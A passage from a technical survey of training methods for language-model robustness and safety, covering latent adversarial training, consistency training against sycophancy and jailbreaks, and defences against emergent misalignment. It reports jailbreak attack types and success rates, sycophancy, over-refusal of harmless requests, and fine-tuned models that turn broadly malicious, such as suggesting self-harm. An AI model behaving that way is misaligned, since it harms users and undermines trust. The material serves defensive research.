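(α/√(Ld)) × u, with each entry of u drawn evenly from −1 to 1

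The scaling keeps the Euclidean norm of the noise near α/√3, however long the text is. With α = 5, 512 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the noise changes each coordinate by at most about 0.0035.

For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, the noise raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model from 29.8% to 64.7%. On three other datasets the gains were between 7 and 10 points. The answers also became longer, growing from an average of 375 characters to 1,062 with Alpaca, and graders tend to prefer long answers. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of length on a Llama 1 model that scored 32.4% without noise. Its score rose to 38.6% when they forced it to write at least as much as the version trained with noise, and to 48.0% when they asked it for long, comprehensive answers. The version trained with noise scored 62.0%, so length explains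 some of the improvement but probably not all of it.

None of this measures robustness. Jain and colleagues say they did not rigorously evaluate the effect on toxicity or on refusals of harmful requests. They also found that noise at the strengths they used never moved a token's vector closer to another token's vector than to its original position. Even a one-letter typo usually changes the tokens, which is a larger change than any the model met in training. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) later tried the method on clinical language models, again to improve task performance.

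### Penalising the slope directly

Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, skip the noise and penalise the Jacobian J itself, along with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The Jacobian gives the slope at one point, but a function can be flat at that point and steep a short distance away. The Hessian measures how quickly the slope changes. Their penalty, called JacHess, adds up both over the model's layers:

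R = Σ_k λ_k (‖J_k‖ + Σ_j ‖H_kj‖)

J_k is the Jacobian of layer k's hidden state with respect to the input vectors, and H_kj is the Hessian of that hidden state's j-th coordinate.

Calculating these tables in full would be far too slow for a large model, so Jukić and Šnajder estimate their size. They multiply the Jacobian J by a random vector v, which requires only one gradient calculation. The squared length of the result, ‖vᵀJ‖², has an expected value of ‖J‖². For example, if J has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, vᵀJ is (3v_1, v_2). When each entry of v has variance 1, the expected squared length is 9 + 1 = 10, the sum of J's squared entries. For the Hessians, they sample a few coordinates of each hidden state, usually ten. Sampling 50 lowered performance, which they attribute to too much smoothing.

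Five models were fine-tuned on the GLUE tasks and then tested on texts in which some tokens had been randomly corrupted. The table compares average scores on clean text with scores after 20% corruption.

| Model | Plain, clean → corrupted | Drop | JacHess, clean → corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 → 67.1 | 8.1 | 78.3 → 72.9 | 5.4 |
| OPT-125m | 69.4 → 61.3 | 8.1 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 3.5 |
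| OPT-1.3b | 82.6 → 74.3 | 8.3 | 84.6 → 80.2 | 4.4 |
| OPT-6.7b | 84.4 → 78.7 | 5.7 | 87.0 → 81.3 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 86.8 → 78.6 | 8.2 | 89.5 → 82.9 | 6.6 |

The drop was smaller with JacHess in four models and the same in OPT-6.7b, where the penalty raised accuracy on clean and corrupted text equally. The clean JacHess scores in the table come from a version that also smooths the model on extra unlabelled text. The corrupted scores probably do too, since OPT-125m scored 73.1 with 10% corruption, while the version without extra text scored only 72.4 on clean input. Without the extra text, the gains on clean input were smaller. LLaMA-2-7b, for example, rose from 86.8 to 87.6 instead of 89.5.

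Jukić and Šnajder's token-replacement result is better evidence of robustness than the benchmark gains of R3F and NEFTune, because their penalty acts on continuous slopes while the test replaced whole tokens. But the corruption was random, and their other robustness test added random noise to the token vectors, so neither test included an attacker searching for the worst case.

### What a hard bound can guarantee

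A penalty makes steep slopes costly at the training examples, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits the slope everywhere. A function f has Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x_1) − f(x_2)‖ ≤ K‖x_1 − x_2‖

for every pair of inputs. For multiplication by a matrix, the smallest such K is the matrix's largest singular value.

Suppose a model with two labels calculates its scores with a matrix that doubles the first input coordinate and halves the second. The matrix's largest singular value is 2, so K = 2. The input (1.5, 2) gives scores of 3 and 1, and the first label wins by 2. If an attacker shifts the input by a distance r, the score vector moves by at most 2r, so the gap between the scores shrinks by at most √2 × 2r. The first label therefore still wins after any shift shorter than 2/(2√2), or about 0.71. This guarantee is valid but cautious, because the attacker would actually need a shift of 0.97. The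 two distances differ because the direction that closes the gap fastest is not quite the one in which the matrix stretches most.

Dividing the whole matrix by 2 lowers K to 1, but the scores also fall to 1.5 and 0.5, so the gap between them shrinks to 1. The safe distance is still 0.71. Reducing the bound on sensitivity helps only if the model also keeps its scores well apart, so a constraint has to apply during training, when the model can adjust to it.

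Multiplying the layers' bounds together gives a bound on how much a chain of layers can amplify a change in its input. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. But together the two layers return the input unchanged, so the true value is 1. Over many layers, this overestimate can become very large.

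In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced Lipschitz bounds throughout a transformer's training. Their methods limit the singular values of each weight matrix after every update, for example by scaling down the whole matrix or reducing only the values that are too large. They found that this is easier with Muon, an optimiser whose updates are limited in size. If an update adds at most η to the largest singular value and weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of it, the two balance when that value is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no singular value can settle above 10. Weight decay under AdamW does not guarantee such a limit.

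A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model's accuracy, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10^264, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Even so, the resulting model's largest activation on one large batch of text was only 160, compared with 148,480 for the unconstrained model. Smaller activations may make training more stable, but measuring them does not test robustness.

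The attack test used a small image classifier. Two networks were both 45% accurate on clean images, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of about 7,600. When an attacker could change the pixels within a fixed limit, the network with the smaller bound stayed accurate under larger changes. A Lipschitz bound limits this kind of attack, but not a hostile prompt that adds a whole paragraph.

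### Attacking the hidden states during training

Latent adversarial training moves the worst-case search from the input to the hidden states. Let h_i be the hidden state that the first part of the model computes for prompt i, and let g be the rest of the model. Training then looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of Loss(g(h_i + δ_i), y_i)

where y_i is the desired response, such as a refusal. The inner step finds the shift δ_i that does most damage, and the outer step changes the weights so that the model still gives the desired response under that shift.

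A linear example shows why this works as a regulariser. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score w · h is positive, and the hidden state h for a harmful request is (1, 0). The weights (3, 4) and (3, 0) both give a score of 3. An attacker who can shift the hidden state by 0.5 can lower the score by up to 0.5‖w‖, which leaves 0.5 with the first set of weights and 1.5 with the second. Training against the attacker therefore favours the second set, which puts no weight on a direction that is unnecessary for the decision.

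Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version. During training, they search for the shift in the model's hidden states that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, rather than the shift that only makes the refusal less likely. They apply these shifts to the prompt's tokens at four layers and limit the size of each shift. To preserve ordinary abilities, they also penalise changes in the model's predictions on harmless conversations. In an appendix, they report that the untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

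They applied this training to Llama-3-8B-instruct and compared it with refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers without attacking its hidden states. The table gives each trained version's average over three runs.

| Measure (%) | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of direct harmful requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
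| Success when another model rewords the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Success when the attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Success of one automated search for a prompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Success of a second automated search | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Success of many examples combined with a search | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

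Unlike the image test, this test used a different kind of attack from the one in training. Training the model against attacks on its hidden states made it harder to attack with text, including text chosen by repeated search. The main drawback was an MMLU score 2.6 points lower than with refusal training. Refusals of harmless requests barely increased.

The version in the last column attacked both hidden states and input vectors during training, so its results do not isolate the effect of attacking hidden states. Sheshadri and colleagues tested attacks on input vectors alone on an older model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and they report that the combination was the most robust on average. The combination used about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training. A rival method that searches for hostile text during training used over 700 times as many passes as the combination.

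The absolute success rates are uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automated grader counted as successful had failed. They also manually found some prompts that still worked against the trained Llama 3 model.

### The same answer with and without the wrapper

Developers do not need to search for a worst case if they already know what the model should ignore. A user might add "I think the answer is B" to a question, or wrap a harmful request in a story. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the altered prompt as it would to the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this.

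Output consistency, a method from Chua and colleagues, first has the model answer the plain prompt. It then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer y to the wrapped prompt, with the loss −log P(y | wrapped prompt). Activation consistency, which Irpan and colleagues introduce, ignores the answer and compares hidden states:

R = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖²

The target h₀ comes from the model before this training and stays fixed. Matching every token made the model behave erratically, so the comparison covers only the tokens that both versions of the prompt share at the end.

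Before training any model this way, the researchers copied the hidden states for plain questions into the small model Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped versions. The share of questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user rose from 49% to 86%, but copying at a single layer raised it only to 65%. The highest share to expect is about 87%, because the model answers 39% of these four-option questions wrongly even without a suggestion. If those errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time by chance.

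In the main test of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), they trained on questions from three datasets and tested on MMLU. The test questions were new, but the prompts again suggested a wrong answer. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer, and the second is its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions. Preference training raises the probability of the model's plain-prompt answer relative to its wrapped-prompt answer.

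| Model | Before | Preference training | Activation consistency | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

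Both forms of consistency training reduced sycophancy by about 10 points or more in the four Gemma models, usually with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model tested, had less room to improve. Output consistency training reduced its sycophancy by 3.2 points, while activation consistency training made almost no difference to sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Using fresh answers mattered in this experiment. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

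### Fewer successful attacks, more refusals

Irpan and colleagues trained each model on between 830 and 1,330 harmful requests that it refused when asked plainly but complied with when they were wrapped in a hostile prompt. They then measured how often wrapped requests from two other collections succeeded, and how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful. The trade-off between the two is clearest in the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

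| Training (%) | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Answers from an older model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Preference training | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Activation consistency | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Output consistency | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

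Output consistency nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 2% before training. Part of this increase came from how Irpan and colleagues chose their settings, since other settings gave fewer refusals but weaker protection. They also left out the examples of harmless requests that developers normally mix in to prevent over-refusal. The increase in refusals was smaller in Gemma 3 27B, where attack success on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0% and the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%.

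The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The attack tests are larger, with about 3,100 wrapped prompts in total, but they mix kinds of wrapper seen in training with new ones. Irpan and colleagues report one success rate for both, so readers cannot tell how much protection extends to new kinds. An attacker who could keep adjusting a prompt against the trained model would also be a harder test than a ready-made collection.

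Irpan and colleagues expected activation consistency to be either too hard to train or much more effective than training for consistent outputs, because it constrains the model's internal computation directly. It worked about as well against sycophancy but much less well against hostile prompts. In Gemma 3 4B, training for consistent outputs moved the hidden states for plain and wrapped prompts further apart, and training for consistent hidden states barely lowered the output loss. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to two prompts without processing them in the same way.

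### When the plain answer is the bad one

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to altered prompts as it does to plain ones, even when its plain responses are unsafe. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 40% of the time when the request is wrapped in jailbreak text. If it refuses the plain request 90% of the time, perfect consistency would raise the 40% to 90%. If it refuses the plain request only 10% of the time, perfect consistency would lower the 40% to 10%. Irpan and colleagues avoided this drop by keeping only prompts on which the model's plain behaviour was already safe, which requires someone to decide what counts as safe.

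*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies both output and activation consistency, and its main concern is the one in its title. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen forms of misalignment a model already has. A model that responds the same way to every wrapper is robust in one sense, but whether it is also safer depends on its original response.

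## Can a penalty stop fine-tuning from spoiling behaviour learned earlier?

Fine-tuning can undo behaviour a model learned earlier. Penalties that keep the model close to its starting point prevent much of this damage, but they also limit the learning developers want. Penalising changes mainly on prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning task has worked better in small experiments. Penalising changes along a few of the model's internal directions can also work, but this protection may fail when the data change or training goes on longer.

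### Harm that spreads beyond the training data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code and no mention of its flaws. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the share of such answers at roughly 20%.

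Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples causes harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals, in which a model only becomes more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers instead of giving it answers to copy.

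Researchers still disagree about why the harm spreads so widely. One explanation is that the model already has an internal direction for a malicious persona, and strengthening it is an easy way to fit the bad examples. Drake and Eberstadt took such a direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to the hidden states of another. About 2.8% of the second model's answers were then misaligned, compared with 1.1% when they added a random direction. The direction therefore had a small causal effect in this test.

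### Staying close to the starting model

The simplest defences keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, called the reference model. During training, both models process the same text, and a penalty grows with the difference between them.

A KL penalty compares next-token probabilities. If the fine-tuned model gives token k a probability p_k and the reference gives it q_k, then log(p_k/q_k) measures their disagreement about that token. Averaging this over the fine-tuned model's probabilities gives

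D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k/q_k)

This is one of the two terms in the symmetrised divergence that SMART uses. Suppose there are only two tokens and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

Now suppose the second token is always the correct one in the fine-tuning data. Its probability is p in the fine-tuned model and q in the reference. The loss is −ln p + λD_KL, and setting its derivative to zero gives

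ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) = 1/(λp)

The left side is the change in the token's log-odds. Without the penalty, training would push p towards 1. With q = 0.1, p settles above 0.999 for λ = 0.1, at 0.48 for λ = 1 and at 0.17 for λ = 10. The result also depends on the reference's probability, q. With q = 0.001 and λ = 1, p settles at 0.18.

An ℓ2 penalty compares hidden states instead:

R = ‖x − x₀‖²

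Here x joins the hidden states from selected layers at every token, and x₀ contains the reference model's hidden states for the same text. Consistency training can use the same squared distance, but it compares two versions of a prompt.

If a small move Δ in the hidden states lowers the task loss by about g · Δ, training minimises −g · Δ + λ‖Δ‖². The minimum is at

Δ = g/(2λ)

so the penalty shrinks movement in every direction by the same factor, whatever that movement does to the output. In the two-word vocabulary used earlier, the hidden state (1.1, −1.1) gives the first word a probability of 0.9. Adding 5 to both coordinates changes no probabilities, so the KL penalty is zero, but the ℓ2 penalty is 50. Moving to (−1.1, 1.1) reverses the prediction, yet the ℓ2 penalty is only 9.7. The KL penalty for that move is 1.76.

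### Four defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested both penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training small matrices to add to them.

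The ℓ2 penalty, LDIFS, compared hidden states at every fifth layer. The other two defences tested, SafeLoRA and interleaving, are not penalties. SafeLoRA treats the weight difference between the instruction-tuned model and the base model as a safe direction. After training, it projects the added matrices onto that direction if they point too far from it. Interleaving mixes harmless instruction-following examples into the training data, in this case 5% extra.

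GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to 24 open-ended general questions, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The researchers also asked questions from the training domain, where a high rate of harmful answers means that the model learned its assigned task. The ideal defence would lower the rate of misaligned answers to general questions without changing the rate in the training domain, which is hard because both kinds of answer are harmful. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage in the training domain.

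| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| SafeLoRA | 2.2 / 33.7 | 19.7 / 9.6 | 5.8 / 33.1 | 15.6 / 5.6 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |

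The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by 91.5% on average but also removed between a third and three-fifths of the in-domain behaviour. Interleaving reduced general misalignment by 87% and left the in-domain behaviour almost intact, but with the security data it raised the share of incoherent answers to general questions from 19% to 26%. Results were similar for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose general misalignment after legal training was 40.8% without a defence and 5.8% with the KL penalty.

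The ℓ2 penalty failed, but this is little evidence against penalising feature distance in general. Kaczér and colleagues varied λ from 0.01 to 1, and neither kind of misalignment changed much. The penalty was probably too weak, since it restrained neither wanted nor unwanted learning, and they did not test larger values.

Most of these scores come from single runs, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold shifts the rates substantially, even when the answers are identical. The large drops with the KL penalty and interleaving are therefore more believable than the ranking between them. The KL defence may also be fragile. Kaczér and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues used a KL penalty to train a model that was misaligned only in a narrow domain, but a little further training without the penalty made it broadly misaligned.

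### Learning that the KL penalty blocks

Kaczér and colleagues measured the harm to legitimate learning by training the model on arithmetic with altered symbols. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so "4 + 2" equals 8. After plain fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems in the three altered versions. With the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, it solved 0% or 1%, no better than before training. Interleaving had almost no effect on learning.

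The reference model presumably gives 6 a very high probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so the correct answer under the new rules starts with a tiny probability. At λ = 0.1, the new answer would still become the more likely one under the two-token calculation if training ran until it converged. Training lasted only one pass through the data, which may have been too short. The effective strength of the penalty also depends on whether the code sums or averages the divergence over tokens.

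The KL penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after plain fine-tuning and 44.6% with the penalty. A task can therefore be new to a model without conflicting much with its existing predictions.

A later version of the paper adds a reinforcement-learning test with Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics, with results averaged over three runs. Training without a penalty raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. Adding a KL penalty reduced the final accuracy to 88% at a strength of 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1, which is slightly below the model's accuracy before training.

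### A penalty that cannot tell wanted from unwanted change

A penalty that treats all changes alike suppresses wanted changes along with unwanted ones, as the formula Δ = g/(2λ) shows. Suppose fine-tuning pulls the hidden state by g = (4, 3), where the first coordinate carries the new task and the second carries general malice. With λ = 1, the state moves by (2, 1.5). With λ = 10, it moves by only (0.2, 0.15), so the penalty prevents most of the change needed for the new task as well as most of the shift towards malice. If developers could apply a strength of 1 to the first coordinate and 10 to the second, the state would move by (2, 0.15).

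Real training is less rigid than this example. In fine-tuning on insecure code, a KL penalty with λ = 0.03 reduced general misalignment to 0.5%, while the in-domain rate stayed at 50%. Perhaps the general shift helps only a little in predicting insecure code, so even a weak penalty outweighs the benefit. In fine-tuning on legal advice, the same λ left general misalignment at 18%. Raising λ to 0.3 almost eliminated it but also reduced the in-domain rate to 0.6%.

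Stopping training early is a simple alternative with a similar trade-off. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases early stopping avoided emergent misalignment completely while keeping over 90% of task performance. When models were trained on reckless medical advice, however, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. A penalty should at least improve on early stopping to justify the extra compute needed to run a reference model.

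### Restraining the model on other prompts

Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the fine-tuning examples themselves, where the developer wants the model to change. Interleaving mostly constrains what the model does elsewhere. If the original model writes the harmless answers, the two methods are closely related. For answers y sampled from the reference distribution Q, the average loss of the fine-tuned model P is

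E[−log P(y)] = H(Q) + D_KL(Q‖P)

The entropy H(Q) does not depend on the fine-tuned model, so training on these answers minimises a KL divergence. This divergence reverses the earlier order of the two distributions and applies to harmless prompts instead of the new task.

In the later version, Kaczér and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-7B answer the harmless prompts itself. With 5% extra data, general misalignment ranged from 0.8% to 4.5% across the four datasets. With 50% extra, it ranged from 0.4% to 0.6%, and the in-domain rates were slightly higher than with plain fine-tuning. The 50% setting gave the best balance of the two in their experiments with this model, but it required training on 50% more text, and between 11% and 15% of the answers to general questions were still incoherent.

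The choice of harmless text matters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tested correct answers from the same field as the bad ones. Even an equal mix of correct and incorrect medical advice caused emergent misalignment in that study, as Kaczér and colleagues report. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to restore a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in response length largely explained the effect. Mixing experiments therefore need to control for length, because the model may otherwise be responding more to the form of the added text than to its content.

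### Removing or adding a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering change the model's activations along particular directions during training, without adding a term to the loss.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), first uses interpretability methods to find directions linked to the unwanted behaviour. During fine-tuning, it removes the component of each hidden state along such a direction v, scaled to length 1:

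h ← h − (h · v)v

If v is (1, 0), removing the component along v turns the hidden state (3, 4) into (0, 4). The model can't lower its training loss by strengthening that component, so it has to fit the data in other ways. Developers stop removing the component after training. Drake and Eberstadt report that this method cut emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

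In the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, removing a single chosen direction reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, whereas removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. This suggests that the choice of direction matters, although each figure comes from one training run.

Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues (2025), does something less intuitive. It adds the unwanted direction to the hidden states during training:

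h ← h + αv

Chen and colleagues call v a persona vector. It is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as malice, and when it does not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the vector means the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

Suppose the bad examples are easiest to fit when hidden states have a component of 5 along v, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights so that they add 4, and this addition can persist on unrelated prompts. If the training code adds the 4 instead, the weights don't need to change to produce it. When developers turn this steering off, the component returns to 1.

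Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering with a vector for evil and α = 5. The table again lists general misalignment first, then the in-domain rate.

| Dataset | 7B, plain | 7B, steered | 32B, plain | 32B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 4.2 / 56.7 | 0.0 / 46.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 40.8 / 31.3 | 0.6 / 0.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 35.4 / 64.3 | 0.4 / 3.2 |
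| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 40.8 / 25.3 | 1.2 / 2.1 |

Steering almost eliminated general misalignment. The model kept most of the in-domain behaviour when trained on insecure code, but lost much or nearly all of it when trained on harmful advice. This is probably because the vector already supplies the malice needed to give harmful advice, so the weights never learn to give it. Developers of a normal product would welcome that loss. Steering also raised the score on the Faroese questions from 40.7% to 48.9% over five runs, which Kaczér and colleagues could not fully explain.

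The method failed badly in the reinforcement-learning test, where accuracy in mathematics was 38% with α = 5 and 91% without steering. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning they are fixed. The evil vector influences what the model writes, so it may produce too few correct answers to learn from.

The sign of the steering also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the malicious persona while training all its weights on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. The same happened with three random seeds, and steering in random directions did not raise it. The example above suggests why. If the training code subtracts 4, the weights must learn to add 8 to reach 5, and the component is 9 once the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction is not a general remedy,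 but their result is stronger evidence against steering with the wrong sign than against ablation, which leaves the weights no way to compensate along the same direction.

### A penalty on twenty features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) adds a loss term that applies only to features that seem to cause misalignment. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once.

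To choose the features, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They looked for features at layer 20 whose activity had changed most. They then kept those that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. For each of the features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

ReLU(z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model under training and z₀ is its activity in the original. If z₀ is 2, a rise to 5 costs 9 and a fall to 1 costs nothing. Features that fall with misalignment have the reverse penalty, and training adds up the costs of all 20.

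Without the penalty, 40% of answers to held-out general prompts were misaligned after training on bad financial advice. The penalty reduced this to 21% at λ = 1,000 and 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with little increase in incoherence.

Penalising the 20 features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained on health, career, legal, educational and car advice, or on vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, average misalignment over six domains fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and in-domain performance fell by a relative 4%. Penalising random features did not work as well. In their comparison, penalising the 20 features kept more of the in-domain behaviour for a given reduction in misalignment than a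 KL penalty or preventative steering. It also did better than inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. They did not compare it with interleaving.

A misalignment direction found in one fine-tuned model may not reduce harmful answers in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its harmful answers, but removing a direction found in a version trained on insecure code increased them. Developers who don't know what a customer's data will teach a model may therefore choose the wrong direction.

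With the penalty on 20 features, misalignment gradually returned over several passes through the data, even at high λ and with the later layers frozen. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the hidden states at layer 20 with those of the original model, the harmful answers stopped, so the cause lay at or before that layer. They searched again and found new features there that could also produce misalignment. Penalising both sets kept the rate of misalignment lower. A model can therefore learn to use other features when the known ones are penalised, which is one motivation for placing concepts in chosen directions from the start of training.

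## Do sparsity penalties make a model's internals easier to read?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to fit a sparse autoencoder to a finished model to find the features behind misalignment before they could penalise them. Sparse training is meant to make this kind of search easier by producing a model with fewer active parts or connections from the start. It has worked in small models, where researchers traced one simple behaviour through nine connections. But those models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Many other sparsity results show only that a model uses few parts for a task, which can still be hard to understand.

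### Activations, weights and connections

In a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, the activations are sparse if only 50 neurons are active on any one text, but each active neuron may still depend on all 1,000 inputs. If each neuron has only five nonzero weights, the weights are sparse, and someone investigating why a neuron became active has five inputs to check.

*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by one of the researchers who worked on weight-sparse transformers, also describes circuit sparsity, in which most features are not connected to most others. Sparse weights guarantee circuit sparsity if the features are individual neurons and channels (a channel is one coordinate of a vector inside the model).

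A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model unchanged. From a hidden state x, it computes a list of feature activations f and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

A sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² between a model's activations x and its reconstruction x̂, often with a sparsity penalty on its features f. These features may be easier to read than neurons, but the added network can also misdescribe the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a related tool in a toy model with known logic. The tool could represent a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones that gave the same answers.

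### Why an L1 penalty produces zeros

An L1 penalty adds up absolute values. For a single weight w, suppose the prediction loss is ½(w − a)², so that prediction alone would choose w = a. With a penalty of λ|w|, the slope at any positive w is

w − a + λ

If a is larger than λ, the slope is zero at w = a − λ. If a is positive but smaller than λ, the slope is positive at every positive w, so training pushes w down to zero. Below zero, the penalty pushes w back up, so the minimum is at exactly w = 0.

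Weight decay shrinks weights but generally doesn't make them exactly zero, because its gradient is proportional to w. The minimum is at a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a is zero. An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount λ to the loss for every nonzero weight, whatever its size. With λ = 0.5, the three penalties have the following effects on a large and a small weight.

| Penalty | Weight that would be 3 | Weight that would be 0.4 |
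|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2 | 0.27 |
| L1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| L0 | 3 | 0 |

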